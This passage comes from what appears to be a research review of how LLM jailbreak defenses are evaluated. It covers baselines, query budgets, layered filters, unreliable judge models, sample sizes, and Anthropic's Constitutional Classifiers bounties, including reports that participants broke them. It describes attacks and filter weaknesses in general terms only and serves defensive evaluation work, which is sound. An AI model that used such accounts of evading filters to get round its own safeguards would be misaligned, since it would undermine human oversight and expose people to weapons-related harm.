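Chang and colleagues ran the other defenses at their default settings, so GuardrailAgent raised 16 times as many false alarms as Llama Guard 4, which flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. It would be fairer to adjust GuardrailAgent to match that rate, as Fomin matched rates when comparing probes with commercial guards. GuardrailAgent might still perform better, but probably by less. The harmless prompts were also easy to recognize as harmless, as most were everyday requests written by ChatGPT.

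Combining two of the existing filters would have made a stronger baseline. PromptGuard caught every prompt from four template-based attacks, and Llama Guard 4 caught all the Base64 prompts, which PromptGuard missed. Averaged over the ten kinds of attack, blocking whatever either filter flagged would have caught at least 83% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.7%, while GuardrailAgent caught 93%.

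Another missing baseline is GPT-4.1-mini with a plain instruction to say whether a prompt is a jailbreak. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the result comes from the stored knowledge and how much from the model's own ability to recognize jailbreaks. The stored knowledge also includes prompts made with GCG and PAIR and papers describing AutoDAN and TAP, four attacks that are also in the test.

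GuardrailAgent also costs much more to run. It takes 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and 3.6 seconds to check an answer. Together the two checks cost about $0.009, or $9,000 per million exchanges. PromptGuard has 86 million parameters and needs a tiny fraction of the computation GuardrailAgent does.

The protected models were ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all from 2023. Chang and colleagues chose them because their safety training is weak, which makes the effect of an external filter easier to see. Using weak models is reasonable for measuring how many known attack prompts a filter recognizes, since a filter that reads only the prompt gives the same result whichever model it protects. But it reveals little about what the filter would add to a newer model. GuardrailAgent caught every prompt from AIM and DevMode, two old role-play templates. In Luo and Han's tests, neither template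 worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, while harmful requests without a template succeeded 5% to 7% of the time.

The comparison does support the narrower claim that GuardrailAgent detects more of these known attacks than three widely used filters do at their default settings. Chang and colleagues also looked separately at prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B. GuardrailAgent stopped 88.5% of these and Llama Guard 4 stopped 64.8%, so GuardrailAgent's lead doesn't come only from flagging attacks that would have failed. The results don't establish that it is the best defense available at a given false-positive rate or cost.

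### Equal effort from the attacker

The number of attempts can affect the measured success rate more than the defense does. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to Vicuna without a jailbreak and counted a request as answered if any attempt worked. The success rate was 58% with five attempts per request, 83% with 15 and 98% with 80. A paper that allowed 80 attempts without a defense but only five with the defense would report a large improvement even if the defense did nothing.

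CASCADE, Luo and Han's evaluation framework, sets one query limit for each group of similar attacks, so an attack with several variants has to divide its queries among them. Luo and Han selected five attacks, from a set of 19, that worked well on undefended models. They started with 15 defenses, dropped some that most degraded the models' ordinary answers, and ran the five attacks against the rest, alone and in combination, under the same query limits. The best single defense was WildGuard, an open classifier with 7 billion parameters, which reduced the attack success rate by 80% when it checked prompts. Adding the much smaller PromptGuard increased the reduction to 87%, and a combination of six defenses reached 97%.

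However, equal query limits don't make the attacks equally well suited to each defense. Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing attacks by testing them on undefended models may miss ones that exploit a particular defense. The rankings are therefore more useful for choosing a defense against ordinary attackers than for predicting how any defense would perform against an adaptive one.

Unequal attack effort can also make a defense look worse. Alotaibi and Ahmed started their attacks on each defense from prompts that an earlier search had found against the bare model, so attacks on the defended model involved more searching in total. On Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 15% without a defense and 50% with one that, like SmoothLLM, votes over altered copies of the prompt. Most of that increase came from better attack prompts. When they sent the same prompts to both versions, the ASR was 42% without the defense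 and 53% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Whether a new layer adds anything

Companies usually run several defenses at once, so a new one is only worth adding if it stops attacks that the others miss. Suppose a share p₁ of attack prompts gets past one layer and a share p₂ gets past another. If both layers see the same prompts, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

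where ρ is the correlation between getting past the first layer and getting past the second. The first term is what independent layers would let through, and the second is the covariance of the two outcomes. If each layer lets through 30% of attacks, two independent layers let through 9%. With a correlation of 0.6, they let through 21.6%, and with a correlation of 1, the second layer adds nothing.

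Alotaibi and Ahmed used this identity to set up their study of seven defense layers on Vicuna-7B. They attacked each layer separately with a search that took that layer into account, then attacked the layers in combination. Each test had 300 attempts, three for each of 100 harmful requests. Without a defense, the ASR was 74%. The "predicted" column below is the share of requests for which the separate attacks beat every layer in the combination.

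| Combination | Best single layer | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Two activation probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Probe and safety prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and voting over altered copies | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All six of these layers | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The six layers and a guard model | 3% | 2% | 2% |

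None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. The six layers together helped, but less than expected from the separate tests. One reason is that the identity applies to a single prompt given to both layers, whereas the separate attacks produced a different prompt for each layer. Some layers also alter the prompt or the model's answer, which changes what the other layers receive.

Adding six more defense layers to the guard model, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, made no measurable difference to security but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. A paper that compared the full stack only with the undefended model would have reported a drop in attack success rate from 74% to 2%, without showing that nearly all of it came from the guard model.

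Which defense works better depends on the attack, though. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested an attack in which a language model rewrote its prompts after reading the target's replies. The guard let through 19%, hardly better than the 22% without a defense. The safety prompt, which had been useless against the first attack, let through only 7%. The second attack had about a thirtieth of the first one's search budget, so a version with a larger budget might beat the safety prompt too.

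It is also hard to predict which layers will complement each other. Excluding the guard, pairs of layers tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, but two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from some requests being easier to get answered than others, so the correlations are weak evidence of which defenses work well together. A more direct test is to attack the existing system with and without the new layer, adapting the attack to each version and using the same effort on both.

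Luo and Han's more encouraging results for combinations don't necessarily conflict with this, since they didn't adapt their attacks to the combined system. Their gains also varied a lot. When checking answers, Llama Guard and WildGuard together cut the ASR by 83.7%. Adding a third guard, XGuard, increased the reduction only to 84.6%.

### When a strong baseline is out of reach

Researchers can fairly reply that the best defenses are often expensive, closed or unreleased. A company can change a closed system during an experiment, and a team that rebuilds an unreleased method from its paper may reproduce it poorly. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models partly because of cost and because providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that keep sending attacks. In pilot runs, the attacks also almost never worked on those models, which left almost no room for a defense to improve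 the results.

These are good reasons to leave out some comparisons, but not the easy ones. Testing the undefended model and a self-reminder takes little more work than testing the defense itself, and anyone can download WildGuard. If the best defense is unavailable, a paper can still claim to beat the defenses it tested.

Testing on older models first is also defensible if a test on a newer one follows. Luo and Han tested their three recommended combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the ASR fell by 85% to 100%. But they didn't run WildGuard or any other single defense on those two models, so it isn't clear how much better the combinations are than a single defense there.

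## How judges, sample sizes and software settings change the reported result

A defense paper can use fair baselines and equal attacker budgets and still report a success rate that other teams can't reproduce. In a position paper for ICML 2026, Beyer and colleagues look for the reasons in each step that produces the attack success rate (ASR), including the list of requests, the attack's software, the way the model generates its answers, and the judge that scores them. Every step adds error, and they argue that the total is sometimes too large for a fair comparison of two defenses.

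### Software settings

GCG's attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across runs on Llama-3.1-8B that used a system prompt and differed only in minor software choices. Without a system prompt, the rate was 47%. The higher rate with a system prompt may surprise readers, since a self-reminder is also text in the system prompt and usually lowers the attack success rate.

Inconsistent use of a system prompt could easily make an ineffective defense look effective. Suppose a team measures the undefended model with a system prompt, then tests the defense using its own code, which omits the prompt. The ASR would drop to 47% even if the defense did nothing, and by the usual formula the defense would appear to have removed between 34% and 45% of the successful attacks.

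*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the paper introducing GCG reports an ASR of 57.0% on Llama-2-7B with AdvBench requests. The paper introducing AutoDAN, a rival attack, reports 45.4% for GCG with the same model, requests and scoring method. Nobody seems to know which setting caused the gap. A team comparing a new defense with published numbers could gain or lose almost 12 percentage points depending on which paper it cites.

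### Model versions and compression

A model's name often covers several different models. OpenAI, for example, has sold a series of dated versions under the name GPT-3.5 Turbo. Evertz and colleagues, whose survey found that most papers don't identify their models precisely, also tested how much this matters. For *Chasing Shadows*, they gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and then tried about 1,000 times to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. An attack succeeded if the model printed the key, so the result didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

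One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key 4.6% of the time, and the next version revealed it 16.1% of the time. If a team tested its baseline on one version and its defense on the other, the difference between the two results would include the effect of the model update.

The two versions of GPT-4 in the experiment scored 9.6% and 8.1%, but with 1,000 attempts each, chance alone could easily produce a gap that small.

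Researchers who run open models often quantize them, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Evertz and colleagues tested quantized models from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke. The table gives the ASR in percent for some of the quantization levels they tried.

| Model and source | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
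| CodeLlama-7B, Ollama | 69.5 | 41.0 | 15.5 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B, TheBloke | 67.4 | 70.4 | 58.2 | 63.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Ollama | 1.6 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, TheBloke | 13.9 | 17.4 | 29.6 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ollama | 32.3 | 22.6 | 16.9 | 10.0 | 21.2 |

The paper concludes that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. That holds for CodeLlama and Llama-3.1, but the 2-bit Llama-2 from Ollama had the lowest ASR in the table. A compressed model's source affects ASR about as much as its number of bits. The description "CodeLlama-7B, 4-bit" fits both a model with an ASR of 15.5% and one with 58.2%. The tests measured whether models kept a password secret, which is a different task from refusing harmful requests, so the effects on jailbreak tests may be larger or smaller.

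The judge is usually a model too, and it also comes in different versions. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues gave three versions of GPT-4 the same instructions for detecting hateful posts. One caught 82% of the posts that people had labelled as hateful and another caught 41%, apparently because the second applied a stricter definition of hate. If a paper names its judge only as "GPT-4", readers can't tell which version it used.

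### How much chance alone can move the number

Even with every setting fixed, the ASR depends on which requests happen to be on the list. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes in 150 trials. The ASR is 50%, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If many teams each drew 150 new requests from the same source and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A common approximation is

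ASR ± 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ number of trials)

which gives 42.0% to 58.0% here. The slightly wider range in the example matches an exact calculation with the binomial distribution.

Suppose a second defense has an ASR of 42% on a different set of 150 requests. The 95% interval for its eight-point lead over the first runs from about −3 to 19 points, so the second defense might be slightly worse. At rates near 50%, each defense must be tested on roughly 770 requests to distinguish a five-point difference from chance. HarmBench has 400 requests, and several of the studies described above used 50.

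Testing both defenses on the same requests can make the comparison much more reliable, because neither defense gets an easier set. The comparison then depends on the requests where the two defenses differ. For example, the attack might succeed against the first defense on 75 of 150 shared requests and against the second on 63, the same 50% and 42% as before. If 20 requests worked only against the first defense and eight only against the second, two equally good defenses would produce a split at least that uneven less than 4% of the time. If the counts were 40 and 28, they would do so about 18% of the time. Both cases give the same two ASRs, so readers need the results for each request to judge whether chance could explain the difference.

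The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which repeated attempts on one request are not. Suppose 150 trials consist of three attempts on each of 50 requests, and attempts on the same request have a correlation of 0.6, close to what Alotaibi and Ahmed measured between two runs of one attack. The trials then carry about as much information as

150 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 68

independent trials, and the interval around 50% widens to roughly 38% to 62%.

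An attack success rate of 0% also has a confidence interval. The adaptive attacks that scored 0% against JBShield on Llama-3-8B used 50 prompts each, so the exact 95% interval for each runs up to 7.1%. A later retest used a better attack and averaged 46%. No reasonable interval would have included that figure, because a confidence interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the attack, the settings and the judge stay the same.

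### From refusal phrases to StrongREJECT

Early jailbreak studies often judged responses by checking them for a list of refusal phrases. Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that this method needs few resources and is easy to repeat, but that a model can avoid every phrase on the list and still write nothing useful. *GuidedBench* gives the example of an answer that just repeats "Sure!"

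StrongREJECT (Souly et al., 2024) was an influential attempt to fix this. It first uses a language model to check whether the answer is a refusal, which scores zero. The language model then rates any other answer for how specific and how convincing it is, and StrongREJECT rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. A vague or rambling answer therefore gets a low score even if it isn't a refusal. The team also released a smaller model trained to give such scores directly.

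Better judges still produce different results. Beyer and colleagues ran two judges on the same 5.27 million model answers, and the resulting ASRs differed by up to 25 percentage points for a single attack and up to 24 points for a single model. With that many answers, chance explains almost none of these differences. The comparison doesn't show which judge was right, because nobody can label five million answers by hand.

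Differences between judges can distort the measured effect of a defense when the gap between their scores varies from model to model, because a defended model is in effect a different model from the undefended one. A constant gap of ten points, for example, would leave every ranking unchanged. But a change of up to 24 points could come from how a judge responds to the defended model's writing style, and in a paper that used only that judge, the change would look like an effect of the defense.

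### Judges compared with people

Researchers can check which judge is right by having people label some of the answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) does this with 596 labelled answers from the set used to validate the HarmBench classifier. The classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose language models used as judges found 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, and 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful.

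Dividing the first rate by the second shows how the choice of judge changes the ASR. The classifier flagged about 17% more answers than people did, while the weakest language model flagged only about 7% as many as people did. A defense team using that language model as its judge would report a very low ASR for almost any defense, or with no defense at all.

The most alarming figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which shares an author, Leo Schwinn, with Beyer and colleagues' paper. It argues that developers check their judges on ordinary answers and then use them on quite different ones. It describes three such shifts. Attacks can distort a model's answers so that they no longer read like normal text. Models also differ in how they write, and a defense may change this further. Some subjects are also harder to judge than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, is harder to spot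 than explicit violence.

To measure the effect, the team ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. StrongREJECT scored all the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. They rated each on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and counted partial compliance or more as harmful. Only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, met that standard. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, but the counts are clear.)

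The team then tried four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a balanced subset, half harmful and half harmless, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on the same requests to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The paper gives two figures for average accuracy over all judges, 53% and 57%. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped, since the AUROC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't help much either, and on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

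People labelled only the answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This excluded the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and kept the harmless answers that judges are most likely to mistake for harmful ones. The study's figures therefore don't measure how accurate judges are on all of a model's answers, or how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed.

Judges do much better on a more ordinary mixture of answers. Mu tested six judges on 400 answers that included refusals. The best, JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions, agreed with people 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and HarmBench 88.3%. On a second set of 330 answers without refusals, JADES reached 95.2% and StrongREJECT 93.0%. High scores are easier to reach on that set because people had labelled only 73 of the answers as successful jailbreaks, so a judge that flagged nothing would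 have scored 78%. Mu also ran StrongREJECT's instructions on a newer language model, whereas *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the small trained version.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless answers in Mu's first set. If a judge with that error rate also caught 90% of harmful answers, and an attack on a fairly safe model produced one harmful answer in 50, the judge would flag 18 harmful and about 57 harmless answers out of 1,000. Only 24% of its flags would be correct. The base-rate fallacy therefore applies to judges as well as detectors, because a judge can be right more than 90% of the time overall and still be wrong about most of the attacks it counts as successful against a strong defense.

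### Scoring guidelines for each question

*GuidedBench* is designed to leave judges less room for interpretation. Huang, Wang and colleagues reduced 1,823 requests from six existing collections to 200, including 180 that every model they tested refuses when asked plainly. For each request, they listed what a useful answer would have to contain, such as particular items or the steps of a process. The judge only checks which of these appear. Three language models acting as judges disagreed with each other much less when they used these lists than when they used earlier scoring methods, and the variance of their disagreements fell by up to 76%.

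Earlier work reported success rates above 90% for some of the eight attacks tested, but none scored above 30.2% on the new benchmark. The drop doesn't show how many of the earlier successes were false, because the requests and models are different and the new score is based on how many points each answer covers. An attack that got a third of the points on every request would score 33%, while an older judge might have counted all of those answers as successes.

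Judges can agree and still be wrong, as the unanimous errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* show. A language model also helped draft the guidelines for subjects on which the team lacked expertise. If a list leaves out a dangerous alternative method, every judge that follows the list will miss answers describing that method. Still, anyone can read the list and argue about what is missing, which is much harder with a judge that only returns a verdict.

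### Errors that favor or penalize a defense

Judge errors can make a defense look worse than it is. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers then read every flagged answer. After software had removed very short answers and ones that mostly repeated the request, they report a false-positive rate of 43% on a Llama-3-8B model with Circuit Breakers, compared with 6% on ordinary Llama-3-8B and 1% to 5% on text models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The judge may have scored answers too highly when they began coherently but later turned into gibberish.

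The team read only flagged answers, so the 43% is probably the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless answers that the judge flagged. With human review, the ASR was 52% against Circuit Breakers and 94% against the ordinary model. If the 43% is the share of wrong flags, the ASRs without review would have been around 91% and 100%, and the defense would have seemed almost useless.

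However, the 52% probably understates what the attack could do. The search stopped at the first flagged answer for each request, so a wrongly flagged answer ended an attempt that might have succeeded later.

Other judge errors make a defense look more effective than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers raised the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose the true ASR is 40% with or without a defense, but the defense changes the model's style enough that the judge misses 34% of harmful answers instead of 10%. Ignoring false alarms, the reported ASR falls from 36% to 26%, and the defense appears to stop more than a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

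Apologetic wording can also sway a judge model. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 language models which of two content sources was safer, and apologies alone shifted the models' preferences by up to 98%. Larger models weren't reliably harder to sway, and using a panel of several judges reduced the problem without removing it. Many defenses train or instruct a model to apologize, so this bias could easily favor them.

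One judge can make both kinds of error at once. For a single attempt per request, the reported rate is

reported ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR)

where TPR and FPR are the judge's own rates. The three-part judge behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones, in a sample of 600 that people had labelled. With those rates, a true ASR of 50% would appear as 39%, and a true ASR of 2% would appear as 3.8%. The judge understates high rates and overstates low ones, with the crossover at about 9%. A defense that really cut the ASR from 50% to 2% would therefore get credit for removing 90% of the successful attacks instead of 96%.

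Researchers can invert this formula to correct a reported ASR, but they need error rates measured on answers similar to the ones being scored. On the leaderboard, the judge missed 33% of harmful answers about biology and 11.4% of those about cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless answers about chemical threats and less than 3% in every other field. A correction based on the average error rates would therefore be wrong for nearly every field.

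Choosing a judge often means accepting one of these errors to avoid the other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), which tests attacks spread over several messages, Llama Guard flagged many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini made fewer such mistakes but agreed less with people overall.

### Why repeated attempts magnify false alarms

Each extra attempt gives the attacker another chance to succeed and the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake, and a single flagged answer counts as a success. Beyer and colleagues give the example of a judge that errs on 2% of harmless answers. After 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. A defense that never let a harmful answer through would therefore have a reported ASR of 64%. To keep the chance of a false success below 5%, the judge could err on no more than about one harmless answer in 1,000,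 and none of the judges above is nearly that accurate.

It is a strong assumption that a judge's errors are independent across attempts. If a judge erred only on the same 2% of requests every time, 50 attempts would produce false successes on only 2% of requests. Real judges fall between these two cases, because their errors depend partly on the subject of the request and partly on the particular answer.

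Repetition has the opposite effect on missed answers, which matter less as the number of attempts grows. A judge that misses 23.6% of harmful answers seriously distorts a test with one attempt per request. But if an attack produces five harmful answers to the same request, the judge would miss all five less than 0.1% of the time, assuming independent errors. False alarms therefore replace missed answers as the main concern when a test allows many attempts.

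False alarms from the judge can change how attacks rank. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for them by multiplying each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people had confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, the attack that Hughes and colleagues studied, had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough and can only lower an ASR, because it removes false alarms without adding back harmful answers that the judge missed. The paper also suggests waiting for several flagged answers per request before counting a success. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, the chance that the model produced at least one harmful answer is 22% after one flag and 92% after ten.

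Some attacks, such as the REINFORCE version of GCG, use a judge's score to guide their search. The search may find prompts that lead to harmful answers, or prompts whose answers the judge wrongly scores as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the answers that people read didn't become more harmful as attacks progressed, which fits the second possibility. But those answers had all passed StrongREJECT's filter, so the comparison left out most of the early failures. Still, REINFORCE often drew stuttering answers from Circuit Breakers, which is a reason to read some of the answers behind its 50% ASR before relying on that figure.

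### The case for living with the noise

Beyer and colleagues also present the arguments for small datasets. They make research faster and cheaper, which matters with attacks as slow as GCG. Requiring thousands of requests would leave the work to a few rich laboratories. And when the effect is large, a small sample is enough to show it. The perplexity-filter experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues used only 50 requests, but its two results, 8% and 88%, have exact 95% intervals of 2% to 19% and 76% to 95%, which are far apart. Small samples are a problem mainly when a paper claims to beat an existing defense by a few percentage points, as many do.

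The second argument is that only imperfect judges can keep up with the number of answers. Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests, too many for any team to read all the answers. They read only the answers the judge flagged as harmful, which was enough to correct the 43% error on Circuit Breakers. But this method only catches false alarms. To estimate how many harmful answers a judge misses, someone has to read a sample of those it passed as harmless, most of which really will be.

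The errors described here are often not random, so they may not cancel out over many papers as random errors tend to. A judge that misscores one model's style will do so in every paper that uses it. Authors also choose their own settings and judge, and even those who choose in good faith are more likely to look for a mistake when a result is disappointing than when their defense has done well. The errors missed by this uneven checking won't cancel out. Jailbreak research may still make progress with noisy measures, as other fields have.

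## Constitutional Classifiers: a laboratory's defense tested in public

Researchers ran most of the retests described so far without being asked to by the defenses' developers. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, paid outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also reported that people broke a version of the filters in a public demonstration.

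This is better evidence than most defenses have, but it comes from several versions of the defense that are easy to confuse. The first three rows of the table come from *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), and the last from Anthropic's February 2025 post about the demonstration.

| Version | What it should block | Who or what attacked it | Refusals on real traffic |
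|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | All four kinds of weapon | About 183 paid participants | About 44% |
| Less cautious version | All four kinds of weapon | Replayed prompts from the paid test | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons | Thousands of synthetic jailbreaks | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters |
| Public demonstration | Chemical weapons | 339 members of the public | Not reported |

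The last two rows may describe the same classifiers, though the post doesn't say so. No version in the table has both a low measured refusal rate and a record of withstanding human attackers.

### How the filters learn what to block

The "constitution" is a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, while explaining the properties of household chemicals is allowed. Anthropic turns the list into filters in three steps:

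1. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests and answers for every topic on the list.
2. Programs remove accidental refusals and make many variations of the rest, by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic trains two language models on the results, together with ordinary harmless text. One checks the user's input. The other reads Claude's answer as it appears, estimates after each token whether the whole answer will be harmful, and stops it if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

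The permitted topics matter as much as the forbidden ones. Adding examples of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because they help the classifier learn the boundary between the two. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list of topics and generate new training data without collecting real attacks.

### The paid attack on the prototype

Sharma and colleagues tested the prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. Participants received a description of the system and ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, who attacked JBShield themselves, Sharma and colleagues used outside attackers who were paid only if the defense failed.

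The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" of effort is the low end of an estimate based on usage logs and participants' reports. The estimated total was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

A language model graded the answers by comparing them with a list of key points from an unrestricted model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unrestricted model's average. For most of the program, participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

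Participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 counted, and none got all ten questions answered. One report appeared to, but it exploited a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues excluded this report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but an attacker who used the bug would still have obtained the answers.

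The 44% refusal rate is a bigger limitation. A chatbot that refuses nearly half its users' requests isn't a usable product, and loosening the filter's thresholds will also let more attacks through. The test shows that a very strict filter can hold off a large group of motivated people, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

### What counts as breaking it

Anthropic aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that making a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs help with most of them and can't tell good advice from bad. If so, a jailbreak that gets only one answer is much less dangerous than a universal one.

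They illustrate this with a simple model. An attacker completes each step with a probability of 95% after a fully detailed answer and 50% after a half-detailed one. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so the model assumes full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise:

chance per step = 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The chance of completing all ten steps falls from 60% with an unrestricted model to 7% with the filters. For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues estimate a reduction of about five orders of magnitude. These calculations assume that an attacker cannot retry a failed step. If an attacker could retry each failed step once, with the same independent odds, the ten-step figures would be about 98% and 58%. Sharma and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration and note that real attackers could recover from some errors.

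Willison was disappointed by the choice of target, since a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. The same reports look quite different under other criteria:

| Criterion | Reports that met it |
|---|---|
| All ten questions answered, at half detail or more | 0 |
| More than six questions answered, at half detail or more | 9 |
| More than five questions answered, in full detail | 0 |
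| The easiest question answered, at half detail or more | More than 30 |
| The hardest question answered, at half detail or more | 4 |

A finding of "no universal jailbreak" can therefore hold even if there are dozens of partial ones. It also depends on the hardest question in the set, because a single question that nobody can get answered rules out a universal jailbreak.

The grading also had errors in the other direction. In many of the high-scoring reports, participants had asked a vaguer, harmless-sounding question or drawn out a very long answer that happened to mention enough key points. Sharma and colleagues read such answers and judged them much less useful than the unrestricted model's. But answers with half the detail already earned the reward, so participants had little reason to look for better ones.

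### Automated tests of the more usable versions

The less cautious version refused far fewer requests, and when Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the bounty, fewer succeeded against it than against the prototype. But participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, so they were a static attack set for the new version. They were also weak attacks, since only about 14% worked on Claude with no filters. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not be representative.

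Sharma and colleagues gave the chemical-weapons version a harder test. They combined published jailbreak techniques, attacks found inside the company, and changes such as translation or encoding, and kept only the prompts that worked on an unrestricted model. The attack success rate was 86% against Claude's ordinary safety training and 4.4% with the filters.

The training and test data both included synthetic attacks, the same problem as with JBShield. To reduce it, the team built a held-out set of 5,681 prompts using techniques absent from the training data, some of them designed to get past classifiers. The paper says the headline result comes from held-out attacks, but Anthropic's post describes 10,000 prompts, so it isn't clear how many resembled the training data. The paper also reports no search for new attacks against the finished version.

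The team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in its jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms within set limits. If that dataset included the test prompts, this choice is what Arp and colleagues call biased parameter selection. It probably made little difference to the results, because there were only two thresholds and thousands of prompts.

A filter that stops an answer partway can act too late. In a check of 10,000 outputs, 117 revealed harmful information before the filter cut them off.

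The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. The paper compared the filters with three ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a filter, and all three stopped fewer attacks, refused more and cost more. Many academic papers leave out sensible baselines like these.

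Chemists face a higher refusal rate than the average. Among 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude alone refused 3.6% and the filters blocked another 3.4%. The filters blocked 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to get a filtered version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The other two people also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal, a distinction that wouldn't matter to an attacker who wants the answers.

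The five days of resistance are weaker evidence than they seem because Anthropic offered no prizes until February 5, when it announced awards of $10,000 and $20,000. It eventually paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

The demonstration also doesn't prove that these filters were weaker than the prototype. If successes come at a steady rate, finding none in 4,720 hours is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 1,600 hours (3 ÷ 4,720). One success in 3,700 hours is well within that limit. The two tests also used different questions and gave different amounts of feedback.

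Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, and it regraded the two participants who had got stuck on the last question.

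### What changed in 2026

Later attackers found ways to disguise a request or an answer so that neither looked harmful when a filter read it alone. Two of these disguises also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test, from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save computation, they then put a lightweight classifier in front of it, and finally replaced this first classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. The probe also contributes to the final decision, because it tends to make different errors from the exchange classifier.

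The laboratory tested each system with another bounty, this time with eight questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets more than five of them answered with at least half the detail. The table gives the compute used for filtering relative to the last-generation system.

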